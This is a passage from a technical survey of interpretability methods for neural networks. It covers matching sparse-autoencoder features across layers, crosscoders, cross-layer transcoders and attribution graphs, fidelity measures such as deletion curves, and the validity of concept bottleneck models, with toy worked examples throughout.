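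| Stripes (1, 0) | Stripes (1, 1) | 0.71 | on 2 of 2 inputs | yes |
| Grass (0, 1) | Mixture (0, 1) | 1 | on 1 of 2 inputs | yes |
| Stripes (1, 0) | Mixture (0, 1) | 0 | on 1 of 2 inputs | yes |

The direction test gives the mismatched pair a higher score than the matching pair, the firing test correctly identifies the matching pair, and all the pairs pass the causation test. Training could easily produce the mixture, because a penalty on active features favours it. The mixture needs an average of 1.5 active features per input, compared with 2 for the dictionary with a separate grass feature.

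The same disagreements occur in real models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, found features that persisted through an 18-layer language model while their directions changed rapidly. Matching by when features fire would count each of these as one feature, whereas matching by direction would count it as several. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, describe the reverse case within a single SAE, where two features can overlap in direction yet never be active together.

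### Matching separately trained autoencoders

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, assume that SAEs at different layers find similar features in a different order. Their method, SAE Match, looks for the reordering that lines them up. It needs no text, only the weights of the two SAEs:

1. Put the features on a common scale. The SAEs they used, for the language model Gemma 2, give each feature a threshold that its strength must pass. Activations grow with depth, and the thresholds grow with them. The method multiplies each decoder vector by its feature's threshold and divides the encoder weights by it, which leaves the SAE's output unchanged.
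2. Find the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ with the smallest total squared distance between decoder vectors $d_i$:

$$\min_{\pi} \sum_i \big\lVert d_i^{(A)} - d_{\pi(i)}^{(B)} \big\rVert^2$$

3. Build longer chains by following the pairing from layer A to B and then from B to C. They expect this approximation to get worse with distance.

In the toy network, the smallest total distance is 1 if layer 2's dictionary contains stripes and grass, and 0 if it contains stripes and the mixture. The pairing with the perfect score therefore matches grass with a different feature. The one-to-one rule also gives every feature a partner, including features that appear or disappear between the layers, and a large distance is the only sign of a poor match.

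To check the matches, Balagansky and colleagues asked a language model whether the written descriptions of matched features meant the same thing, in about 1,600 comparisons covering 100 chains of 16 layers. Features separated by smaller distances had more similar descriptions. But the model judged almost no pairs in the early layers to be the "same", and the number began to rise only after layer 10. Matched features in the early layers still fired together to some extent, so poor descriptions may be part of the reason for the low number. Balagansky and colleagues attribute it mainly to the wide variation among the early SAEs in how many features they activated at once.

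A later method, described in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026), found substantially more pairs of features that a language model judged similar, both in adjacent layers and between the first and last. But when it substituted one layer's features for another's, its results were only competitive with those of other methods, so similar descriptions don't guarantee that features are interchangeable.

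### Features that another training run would not find

A feature may lack a match at the next layer because the concept ends there, or because the next SAE happened to miss it. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often SAEs miss features in this way. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. All of them received the same activations in the same order, so only their random starting weights differed. For each feature in one SAE, they calculated the share of the other 95 that contained a close counterpart:

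$$p_i = \frac{1}{95} \sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_j \cos\big(d_i,\ d_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big]$$

The average was about 0.75. Just over half of the features (52.2%) reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 9.8% reappeared in at most 5%. Requiring one-to-one matches, the stricter procedure behind the terms "shared" and "orphan" features, gave nearly the same result. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) credits those terms to Paulo and Belrose.

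This gives a benchmark for matching across layers. If a study paired layers 7 and 8 by the same rule and found partners for 75% of the features, that would be about as good as pairing layer 7 with itself, so the unmatched quarter would not show that any concept had ended. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that next-layer matches in GPT-2 occur mostly among stable features, so a list of features that "disappear" probably includes many that arose by chance in training.

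Unstable features matter less to the model. They are active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and removing them did less damage than removing stable features, even when the researchers removed four times as many. They also tend to respond to surface patterns. The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of the automatic explanations for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones.

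Longer training reduced the share of unstable features only to about 8%. An older type of SAE, which penalises the total strength of the active features, had almost none (0.3%), but it explained only 83.3% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89.2% for the main type.

Some instability arises because several descriptions fit the same activations equally well. In a synthetic test, Gerasimov and colleagues created 100 true features in 32 dimensions and placed 20 of them in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time because each SAE recovered the plane with different directions within it. The unstable features in GPT-2 also lie in a region that different runs recover consistently. For such features, matching whole regions between layers may make more sense than matching single directions.

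A readable description is not enough to validate a feature. In a null baseline that used SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, but automatic explanations could still score highly.

### One dictionary for all layers

A researcher can avoid matching by training a single SAE on the activations of every layer, so that feature 512, for example, is the same feature at every layer. Lindsey and colleagues credit this idea to Yun and colleagues, and point out that it treats features at different layers as the same only if they have the same direction. A concept whose direction changes from layer to layer would need several features.

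Crosscoders allow for drift. A crosscoder reads all the layers together and gives each feature one strength per token, but a separate decoder vector at each layer:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l E_l\, a_l(x) + b\Big), \qquad \hat a_l(x) = D_l\, f(x) + b_l$$

Here $E_l$ and $D_l$ hold the encoder and decoder vectors for layer $l$. Training minimises

$$\sum_l \lVert a_l(x) - \hat a_l(x) \rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_i f_i(x) \sum_l \lVert d_{l,i} \rVert,$$

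where $d_{l,i}$ is the decoder vector of feature $i$ at layer $l$. The first sum penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second charges each feature for its strength multiplied by the total length of its decoder vectors, with $\lambda$ setting the price. In the toy network, a single stripes feature could write $(1, 0)$ at layer 1 and $(1, 1)$ at layer 2.

In the 18-layer model, most crosscoder features were strongest at one layer and faded on either side, often gradually. Their directions were much more stable than expected by chance but still drifted substantially, even across layers where the features remained strong. With the same number of features, the crosscoder achieved a lower loss than separate SAEs, but it needed about twice as much computation to reach the same loss.

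A crosscoder feature cannot fail the firing test, because it has only one strength to compare. This is another case of imposed agreement. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, therefore asked how many layers a feature's strength depends on. They set one layer's activations to zero at the crosscoder's input, measured the average relative change $S_i^l$ in the feature's strength, and repeated this for each layer:

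$$\text{coherence}_i = \frac{\sum_l S_i^l}{\max_l S_i^l}$$

With eight layers, the coherence ranges from 1 (the feature depends on one layer) to 8 (it depends equally on all of them). If removing one layer changes the feature's strength by 80% and removing any other layer changes it by 10%, the coherence is $(0.8 + 0.7)/0.8 \approx 1.9$. Standard crosscoders averaged about 2 in Pythia-410M, a small language model. The same ratio calculated from the lengths of the decoder vectors was above 7, so features that seem to span the model may get most of their information from one or two layers.

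The concept may still be present in the other layers. Once a crosscoder can read a concept at one layer, reading its copies at the others adds little.

The proposed remedy, the fmxcoder, ties the layers' weights together and randomly hides 5% of the layer inputs during training. In Pythia-410M, coherence roughly doubled, and a language model judged 1,324 of the 16,384 features to be meaningful concepts, up from 128. However, some of the extra coherence comes from the training method itself, because hiding layers rewards features that read from several of them. Features also don't need this extra coherence to be useful for classification. Averaged over six tasks, the F1 score was 47.4 for the standard crosscoder, 65.0 for separate SAEs and 68.1 for the fmxcoder. An fmxcoder trained without hiding layers scored highest, at 74.3, though its coherence was still about 2.

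### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

To study causation between features, researchers often use transcoders instead of SAEs. Each transformer layer contains an attention part and an MLP, which processes each token separately. A transcoder learns to predict the MLP's output from its input using a few active features, so it can take the MLP's place. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

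$$f_l = \text{JumpReLU}(E_l\, r_l), \qquad \hat m_l = \sum_{k \le l} D_{k \to l}\, f_k$$

The vector $r_l$ is the residual stream that the MLP reads, $\hat m_l$ is the MLP's predicted output, and JumpReLU sets strengths below a threshold to zero.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained CLTs on an 18-layer model and on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, then used them to draw attribution graphs. An attribution graph shows how active features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. The researchers replace the MLPs with the CLT and add correction terms, so that the activations and outputs match the original exactly on that prompt. They also fix the attention patterns and the rescaling steps at their original values, which makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

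$$A_{s \to t} = f_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the direct routes from the decoder vectors of $s$ to the encoder vector of $t$. The incoming edges sum to the input that $t$ receives before its threshold. Finally, pruning removes about nine-tenths of the nodes while reducing the explained behaviour by about 20%.

For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", using a separate transcoder for each layer produced a graph with a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) collapsed them into features at layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read but hides an interaction visible in the per-layer version, where Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature and the two kinds then reinforced each other. The example also shows that causation alone can't establish that two features represent the same concept, since the Copenhagen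 features activate a feature for a different concept, Denmark.

The correction terms guarantee the right output on the chosen prompt, so that agreement is not evidence for the graph. Ameisen and colleagues report several more informative checks:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Same top next token after replacing the MLPs, without corrections (18-layer model) | 50% of prompts |
| Average path from input to output | 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for per-layer transcoders |
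| Rank correlation between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of removing it | 0.72 |
| Similarity of a perturbation's effects in the graph's model and the original, one layer later | cosine about 0.8, normalised error about 0.4 |

The last result gets much worse over more layers as the discrepancies compound. A graph's links between nearby layers are therefore more trustworthy than its long chains.

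The case studies also used fairly coarse tests, in which the researchers usually changed whole groups of features and chose the range of layers with the largest effect. For the sum 36 + 59, suppressing the features for "ends in 6" made Haiku answer 98, which has the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92, with the last digit of 6 + 6. Because the graphs hold attention patterns fixed, they can't show why the model attends to one token and not another. On a multiple-choice question, the graph linked the answer "B" to the option labelled B but did not show how the model had identified it as correct.

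Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research, reports that several groups have since re-implemented attribution graphs with both kinds of transcoder and reproduced many of the original findings.

### When a transcoder skips a step

The design that lets a CLT shorten chains may also reward it for leaving out real steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at ICML 2026, makes this argument, and a LessWrong post with nearly the same title gives the details. The researchers built a two-layer network that checks whether its first two inputs differ and its last two also differ. The first layer detects the differences and the second combines them. A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without activating any feature at the second layer. Instead, eight features at the first layer worked as a lookup table and wrote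 the final answer directly. The original network fails without its second-layer neuron, so the CLT had skipped a step that the network needs.

The sparsity penalty helps to explain this. The CLT concatenates all of a feature's decoder vectors and penalizes the length of the result. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers, the concatenated vector has length $\sqrt{9} = 3$, whereas nine separate features would have a total length of 9. The penalty is therefore lower when one early feature replaces several later ones. The crosscoder loss adds the lengths separately, so it would give 9 in both cases.

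Evidence from real models fits this account. In GPT-2, a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) often had more than three times as many active features at the first layer as at later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained together had similar numbers at every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all of the CLT's contributions to the output came from its first two layers, while the contributions of the per-layer transcoders built up steadily across layers.

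The researchers also compared graphs of Gemma predicting "sell" as the next word in a software licence. The per-layer version contained features for lists of present-tense verbs. These fired on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls, and suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling". The CLT had no equivalent features, and its graph suggested that the model had simply memorised the licence.

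They acknowledge that nobody knows the true steps in Gemma. The CLT may be right, and the intermediate features may be artifacts of the per-layer transcoders. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread discusses a toy problem, computing absolute values, where an ordinary transcoder can also use a different mechanism from the model it imitates.

Some replies on LessWrong question how much the result matters. One reader said they cared about a skipped step only if it led to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on values outside its 16 training inputs. The researchers liked the test but replied that two circuits can give the same answers everywhere and still work differently.

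Another reader had already tried the proposed remedy of penalizing each decoder vector separately. In CLTs for Qwen 3, it made little difference to how active features were spread over the layers. This report is informal, but it suggests that the low penalty on decoder vectors is not the whole explanation. The toy network shows that a CLT can skip a necessary step, but how often this happens in language models is unknown.

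### A codebook between two layers

Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, link two layers through a fixed list of concepts. Their network, CLVQ-VAE, takes a word's activation at a lower layer, adjusts it slightly and replaces it with one of the vectors in a learned codebook. A decoder then predicts the activations at a higher layer. If $z$ is the adjusted activation, $e$ the chosen codebook vector and $a_h$ the higher layer's activation, training minimises

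$$\lVert a_h - \hat a_h \rVert^2 + 0.1\,\lVert z - e \rVert^2.$$

During training, the network samples from the five nearest codebook vectors, favouring closer ones, so that it uses more of the codebook. Each word gets exactly one concept, so there is no combination of features to interpret. However, the decoder also has access to the activations before they are replaced, so it may predict the higher layer while making little use of the codebook.

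To test the concepts, Garg and colleagues removed the chosen vector's direction from a sentence's representation and measured how much a probe's accuracy fell. The table shows the percentage drop for three of their twelve model-dataset combinations.

| | CLVQ-VAE | Same method, one layer | Cross-layer SAE | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 93.2 | 92.8 | 50.3 | 28.6 |
| RoBERTa, toxic comments | 32.8 | 1.1 | −0.6 | 38.3 |
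| BERT, news topics | 13.0 | 10.0 | 55.2 | 10.5 |

Using two layers made a large difference for toxic comments and almost none for film reviews. Removing the direction also cut the probe's accuracy on film reviews to 5.9%, which is odd because random guessing gives about 50%. The removal must have reversed most of the probe's answers, since a loss of information would have left accuracy near 50%. The test takes place entirely at the lower layer, so it can't show that a codebook vector represents the same concept at the higher one.

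### Tracing concepts through image classifiers

In image classifiers, whose layers often differ in size, the Visual Concept Connectome links concepts by causal effect instead of direction. It groups image regions into concepts at several layers, then uses a sensitivity test modelled on TCAV to estimate how strongly each concept affects concepts at later layers. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) object that it finds concepts separately for each class, which limits what it can reveal about concepts that classes share, such as wheels. They also object that it estimates a concept's importance afterwards, because the classifier itself does not compute with the concepts.

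FaCT is a classifier that does. It consists of "B-cos" layers, which have no offsets. A unit with weights $w$ of length 1 computes

$$(w \cdot x)\,\lvert \cos(w, x) \rvert^{B-1}$$

for an input $x$ and a fixed number $B$. On any given input, this is the same as multiplying $x$ by a fixed list of weights, so a stack of such layers reduces to a single matrix. FaCT also has SAEs at several depths, and later layers receive only what the SAE reconstructs. The score for a class is therefore an exact sum of contributions from the concepts at any one of these depths, and the contributions of earlier concepts to later ones follow in the same way. In one image, the early concept "yellow" supplies 4.3% of the score for "school bus".

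An exact sum still does not predict what would happen without a concept, because the matrix depends on the input. For example, with $B = 2$, $w = (1, 0)$ and $x = (3, 4)$, the cosine is 0.6, so the output is $3 \times 0.6 = 1.8$. The second number in $x$ contributes nothing to this output, but setting it to zero raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3. FaCT also explains only its own decisions, so someone with an existing classifier would have to replace it, although FaCT's accuracy on ImageNet remains competitive.

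Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also measure whether a concept picks out similar things in different images. For each image, they average the features that DINOv2, a separate vision model, computes at every location, giving more weight to locations that activate the concept. They then compare these averages across pairs of images by cosine similarity, giving more weight to images where the concept is strong. To get the C²-score, they subtract the result for a concept with random locations. A high score makes a name such as "wheel" more credible, but it does not show that a wheel concept at one layer matches one at another. The score also depends on which things DINOv2 represents similarly.

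CLTs also work on image models. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) used them to replace the MLPs in vision transformers and found that the models could still classify images without task-specific training.

### Copied and rewritten features

Suppose features 512 and 90, from separately trained SAEs at layers 8 and 9, have the same direction and fire on the same inputs. This adds some evidence beyond feature 512 alone, because a direction found in two training runs is less likely to be an accident of one of them. A longer chain of matches can also indicate roughly where a concept enters the residual stream and where it disappears. But the residual stream would carry the direction from layer 8 to layer 9 even if layer 9 did nothing with it. Suppressing feature 512 would then weaken feature 90 automatically, so passing the causation test would add very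 little evidence.

A more informative test hides feature 512 from layer 9's own computation but leaves the copy in the residual stream. The LessWrong post recommends breaking the connection between layers in a similar way to find out whether a CLT has skipped a step. The toy network shows how to interpret the result if we treat layer 2 as a copy of layer 1 plus a contribution of its own:

$$(c,\ s + c) = (c,\ s) + (0,\ c)$$

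Setting $c$ to zero in the contribution, but not in the copy, leaves $(c,\ s)$. A stripes feature that reads the first number does not change, so it depends only on the copy. The mixture feature reads the second number, which falls from $s + c$ to $s$, so it depends on what layer 2 does with $c$. Neither result shows whether the network's output depends on the feature.

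## Measuring how much a concept explains of the output

To find out how much a network's output depends on a concept, researchers change the concept at one layer, run the rest of the network and measure how much the output changes. The resulting fidelity score can describe one concept vector or a set of them. It depends on the kind of change, the way of comparing outputs and the layer, so two scores for the same concept can differ a lot even when both are correct.

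### Small steps and removals

Li and colleagues fit most of these scores into one formula. If $g$ is the upper part of the network, $\xi$ is an edit to the activation $a$, and $\delta$ measures the difference between two outputs, then

$$\text{fidelity} = \text{average over } a \text{ of } \ \delta\big(g(a),\ g(\xi(a))\big).$$

The measurement uses two edits to the activation, a small step and a removal. A small step moves the activation a tiny distance $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the concept's strength fastest. A removal makes the smallest change that brings the strength to zero. When the strength is $v \cdot a$, a small step adds $\epsilon v / \lVert v \rVert$ to the activation $a$, and a removal subtracts the part of $a$ that lies along $v$, which is the simplest form of erasure. For an active SAE feature, whose strength is $v \cdot a + b$, a removal instead subtracts $\frac{v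 \cdot a + b}{v \cdot v}\, v$. If the feature is inactive, its strength is already zero and a removal changes nothing.

The difference $\delta$ can be the change in the training loss or in the score of the predicted or correct class. It can also be the divergence between the two output distributions, which covers every possible output. The sensitivity behind the TCAV score measures how a class score changes with a small step along the concept direction.

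### Keeping or deleting a set of concepts

Two further measures apply to sets. Sufficiency asks how much of the output survives if the researcher keeps only the chosen concepts, and comprehensiveness asks how much disappears if the researcher deletes them. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for language models, used both to judge highlighted passages of text. Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, apply them to the $k$ SAE features that contribute most to a class score $\ell$:

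$$\text{Suff@}k = \text{average of } \frac{\ell_{\text{full}} - \ell_{\text{keep}}}{|\ell_{\text{full}}|}, \qquad \text{Comp@}k = \text{average of } \frac{\ell_{\text{full}} - \ell_{\text{removed}}}{|\ell_{\text{full}}|}$$

A good set has low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness, but some papers, including *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020), reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better.

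The measures give different results when a layer holds the same information twice. Suppose features $A$ and $B$ both detect stripes, $G$ detects grass, and the later layers compute the zebra score as $8\max(A, B) + 2G$. For a striped animal on grass, all three features equal 1.

| Edit | Zebra score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | |
| Keep only $A$ | 8 | sufficiency 0.2 (good) |
| Delete only $A$ | 10 | comprehensiveness 0 (bad) |
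| Keep only $A$ and $B$ | 8 | sufficiency 0.2 (good) |
| Delete $A$ and $B$ | 2 | comprehensiveness 0.8 (good) |

Feature $A$ alone produces most of the score, but deleting it does not change the score because $B$ compensates. A researcher who tested only deletion would wrongly conclude that the network does not use stripes.

This can happen only if something nonlinear follows the layer. If the score is a plain weighted sum, the kept and deleted parts add up to the whole. The two measures then add up to 1 whenever the full score is positive, so reporting both gives no more information than reporting one. Zhu and Luo's test is of this kind, apart from a constant offset, because they trained a linear classifier on the final-layer activations of three vision models. This additivity also explains why some of their values fell outside the range from 0 to 1. If the deleted features were lowering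 the class score, the remaining features give more than the full score.

The classifier, given only the top ten concepts that the models shared, chose the same class as it did with the full dictionary on 62 to 88% of images. Removing those ten concepts instead reduced agreement to 26 to 48%. The concepts matter more than random directions, which did worse on both measures. But both measures use the dictionary's own reconstruction as the baseline, which captures about 60% of the variance in the activations, so they don't account for anything the dictionary misses.

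*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) compares the network's output with that of a surrogate, a simpler function that computes the output from the concepts alone. Any simplification that makes the surrogate easier to understand shows up as lower fidelity to the network's output.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A researcher can also delete concepts one at a time instead of fixing $k$, starting with the most important, and plot accuracy against the share deleted. Suppose accuracy falls from 100% to 40%, 20% and 0% as three concepts are deleted. The area under this curve is $(0.7 + 0.3 + 0.1)/3 \approx 0.37$. Deleting the least important first might take accuracy from 100% to 90%, 70% and 0%, for an area of 0.70. Insertion starts with every concept at zero and restores the most important first. *FACE* (2025) scores deletion by the area over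 the curve and insertion by the area under it, so that higher is better for both.

Every ordering of the same concepts starts and ends at the same accuracy, so the area under the accuracy curve tests whether the ranking is right. A good ranking scores just as well when the concepts are badly named. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) includes random and reversed rankings, which are suitable controls.

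Deletion also requires a replacement value. The same study tries zeros, equal weights for all concepts, and the average over the training data. The choice matters, since a network may fail on an activation full of zeros simply because none occurred in training. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes a method, ROAR, that separates this effect from real importance by retraining the model on the altered inputs. But retraining produces a different network, so the score no longer describes the original. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen concepts as a check takes less compute, though it only corrects for damage that any deletion would cause.

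*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score, and warns that such scores can be sensitive to settings like the replacement value.

### Testing the measures themselves

Li and colleagues tested fidelity measures the way psychologists test questionnaires. They took 100 neurons and 100 SAE features from the middle of Pythia-70M, a six-layer language model, and scored each one on ten batches of 256 sentences.

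A reliable measure gives similar results when repeated. Computing each score twice on the same text showed little, since the fidelity measures involve no randomness. Consistency between batches was a harder test. If $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of the concepts' scores on batch $j$, and $\sigma_{\text{all}}^2$ is the variance of their totals over all $J$ batches, then

$$\alpha = \frac{J}{J-1} \cdot \frac{\sigma_{\text{all}}^2 - \sum_j \sigma_j^2}{\sigma_{\text{all}}^2}.$$

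This value is close to 1 when the batches agree on which concepts score high. Li and colleagues required at least 0.9, a conventional minimum. Only one fidelity measure fell short, the effect of a small step on the training loss. They suspect the cause is the way training couples the gradient to the loss.

The threshold of 0.9 is less strict than it sounds, because with ten batches of equal variance, $\alpha$ reaches it when the average correlation between two batches is only 0.47. A measure can pass and still rank concepts quite differently from one batch to another, so results from 256 sentences are less reliable than results from 2,560.

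A valid measure captures what it is supposed to capture. Li and colleagues could check this for readability by comparing automatic scores with human ratings. No one knows the true fidelities, so they checked whether the fidelity measures agreed with one another and differed from the readability measures. The rank correlation among fidelity measures averaged about 0.5, compared with 0 to 0.3 between fidelity and readability measures.

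Without ties, a rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) of 0.5 means that two measures put three quarters of concept pairs in the same order. Measures that used the same edit or the same output difference agreed more, which suggests that part of each score reflects the method. The pattern was similar at an earlier and a later layer of Pythia-70M and in the middle of GPT-2, both small models, though consistency was slightly better in deeper layers.

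### Layers that the network can bypass

In *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022) measured fidelity at about 20 layers in each of four image networks. UNet and DeepLabV3+ assign a class to every pixel, while YOLOv5 and YOLOv6 draw boxes around objects. They treated each channel (one filter's map of responses across the image) as a concept. In a procedure they call concept flipping, they set channels to zero in order of importance and recorded the change in the class score for 100 predictions per network. They also ran the insertion version.

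The table shows flipping scores, averaged over layers, for several ways of ranking channels. Relevance propagation passes the output score back through the network, dividing it at each layer in proportion to each channel's contribution. The two versions differ in how they treat small and conflicting contributions.

| Ranking by | UNet | DeepLabV3+ | YOLOv5 | YOLOv6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4.81 | 3.66 | 1.81 | 1.09 |
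| Relevance propagation (γ rule) | 4.90 | 2.78 | 2.02 | 1.34 |
| Relevance propagation (ε rule) | 4.32 | 3.24 | 2.39 | 1.45 |
| Average activation | 2.91 | 2.11 | 1.43 | 1.00 |

Ranking by activation did worst because a channel can respond strongly to something in the photo that doesn't affect the prediction. The scores are in each network's own output units, so UNet's scores can't be meaningfully compared with YOLOv6's.

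Flipping can also expose an unwanted dependence. Removing dog concepts from YOLOv6 lowered the "frisbee" score by about 6% in photos with a dog and had no significant effect in photos without one. The photos without a dog are a good control, because general damage to the model would have lowered their scores too.

Fidelity varies widely between layers, which the averages in the table don't show. In UNet, it fell with depth through the first half of the network, up to layer 10. Dreyer and colleagues attribute such differences to shortcut connections. UNet compresses the image in stages and then expands it, and shortcuts carry the output of each early stage directly to a late one. Much of the information can therefore reach the output without passing through the deepest layers. Repeating the test with the shortcuts cut could confirm this explanation.

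A simple case shows how to interpret a low score at a bypassed layer. Suppose the output is

$$0.9\,c_1 + 0.1\,c_2,$$

where $c_1$ is the value of $c$ at layer 1, which reaches the output through a shortcut, and $c_2$ is the copy that layer 2 makes of it. When $c = 1$, removing the concept at layer 1 takes the output from 1 to 0, because layer 2 then copies a zero. Removing it at layer 2 takes the output only to 0.9. The low score at layer 2 correctly indicates that the output depends little on that copy. It would be wrong to conclude that the network ignores $c$ or that the layer-2 vector is inaccurate.

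To check whether the network bypasses layer 2 or the vector is bad, the researcher can delete the layer's whole activation. If the output again falls only to 0.9, the concept accounts for everything the layer contributes. If it falls to 0, the layer contributes a lot, but the vector explains little of that contribution. Later layers can also compensate for a removal, which lowers the score even when there is no shortcut around the layer.

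In a transformer, the residual stream carries each layer's input past that layer unchanged. Removing a concept from what layer 10 adds therefore leaves all earlier copies in place, while removing it from the residual stream after layer 10 deletes those too. The two experiments can give very different scores for "layer 10", so researchers have to specify which one they ran.

### Comparing scores across layers

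Even without a bypass, raw scores from different layers are hard to compare. In the toy network, the difference-of-means vectors for stripes are $(1, 0)$ at layer 1 and $(1, 1)$ at layer 2, and they are exactly layer consistent. Their fidelity scores still differ:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in output per unit length of a small step | 1 | 0.71 |
| Output after removing the concept | $s$ | $s/2$ |
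| Mean squared change in output after removal | 1 | 1.25 |

The small step has less effect at layer 2 than at layer 1 because the vector is longer there, so a step of fixed length covers less of it. The removal has more effect at layer 2 because $v \cdot a = c + (s + c) = 2c + s$, which contains some grass, so subtracting it eliminates the stripes and half of the grass.

The scale of a layer's activations creates a similar problem in real networks. If we multiply one layer's activations by 10 and divide the next layer's weights by 10, the network computes the same outputs. But small-step scores at that layer fall to a tenth of their previous value, while removal scores stay the same. Making each step a fixed percentage of the layer's typical activation length solves this.

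Deleting ten channels removes 16% of a layer with 64 channels but 1% of a layer with 1,024. Deleting the same share of each layer is therefore fairer than deleting the same number of channels, but importance may still be concentrated in a few channels at one layer and spread out at another. For this reason, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compare ways of measuring importance only on the same concepts at the same layer.

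For comparisons between layers, a researcher could express each score relative to what is possible at that layer:

$$\frac{\text{effect of the concept} - \text{effect of random removal}}{\text{effect of deleting the whole layer} - \text{effect of random removal}}$$

If the effects are 0.30 for the concept, 0.05 for a random direction and 0.55 for the whole layer, the ratio is $(0.30 - 0.05)/(0.55 - 0.05) = 0.5$. This ratio distinguishes a weak concept from a weak layer. It becomes unstable when the network bypasses the layer almost completely, because the denominator is then close to zero, so the raw effects should appear beside it.

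### Accurate predictions from random concepts

A concept bottleneck model predicts a class from concept scores alone. In the post-hoc version, researchers freeze an existing network, compute $K$ concept scores from one layer's activations, and train a new classifier on those scores. High accuracy seems to be strong evidence that the concepts are sufficient, since their scores are the classifier's only input.

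Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the concept vectors with random ones. As they added more random vectors, accuracy approached that of the original network without a bottleneck. Models with meaningful concepts did only marginally better than models with the same number of random vectors. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) reports that 64 random concepts were enough for 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

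The toy network shows why. Layer 2 holds two numbers, $(p, q)$, and the output is $q$. Two arbitrary vectors, $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$, give the meaningless scores $r_1 = 3p + q$ and $r_2 = p + 2q$. A linear classifier can undo the mixing:

$$\frac{3 r_2 - r_1}{5} = \frac{3p + 6q - 3p - q}{5} = q$$

If a layer's activations vary in only $m$ independent directions, projecting them onto $m$ random vectors almost certainly preserves all their information, however many dimensions the layer has. A classifier can then reconstruct the activations from the projections, whatever concepts the vectors are named after. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that the information is preserved for activations in a flat subspace and argue that something similar holds for curved ones. Because $m$ can vary with depth, a concept set needs to be compared with the same number of random vectors at the same layer.

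Concept names can be irrelevant even when a model uses very few concepts. In examples from *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), a model called VLG-CBM still classified images correctly from one or two concepts after random text replaced every concept name. Its labelling step searched each training image only for the concepts assigned to that image's class, so the labels revealed the class.

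*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) removes the trained classifier and matches an image's concept scores with scores computed from the class name. This rules out the simplest way to undo the mixing. Training still rewards correct classes as well as correct concepts, so accuracy alone would not validate these concepts either.

### Two sources of error and a test with known concepts

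Schmalwasser and colleagues then tested the concept scores directly on Elements, whose images are labelled with the true colour, shape and texture. Each test image showed one object from one of 36 classes. They compared the trained classifier with a fixed rule that combines the concepts correctly, so that a red, striped square counts as a "red striped square". All figures are percentages.

| Source of the concept vectors | Concepts read correctly | Classes, trained classifier | Classes, correct rule |
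|---|---|---|---|
| Images from the task itself | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Several objects, all sharing the concept | 70 | 100 | 99 |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 89 | 100 | 85 |
| Visually different images | 77 | 100 | 21 |
| Task images, 25% of labels randomly wrong | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| Task images, labels from CLIP | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| Task images, labels from DINOv3 | 58 | 100 | 78 |
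| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 85 | 100 | 4 |

Three existing vision models, CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO, supplied concept labels automatically. The trained classifier was almost perfect in every row, including one where the correct rule was barely better than guessing (about 3%).

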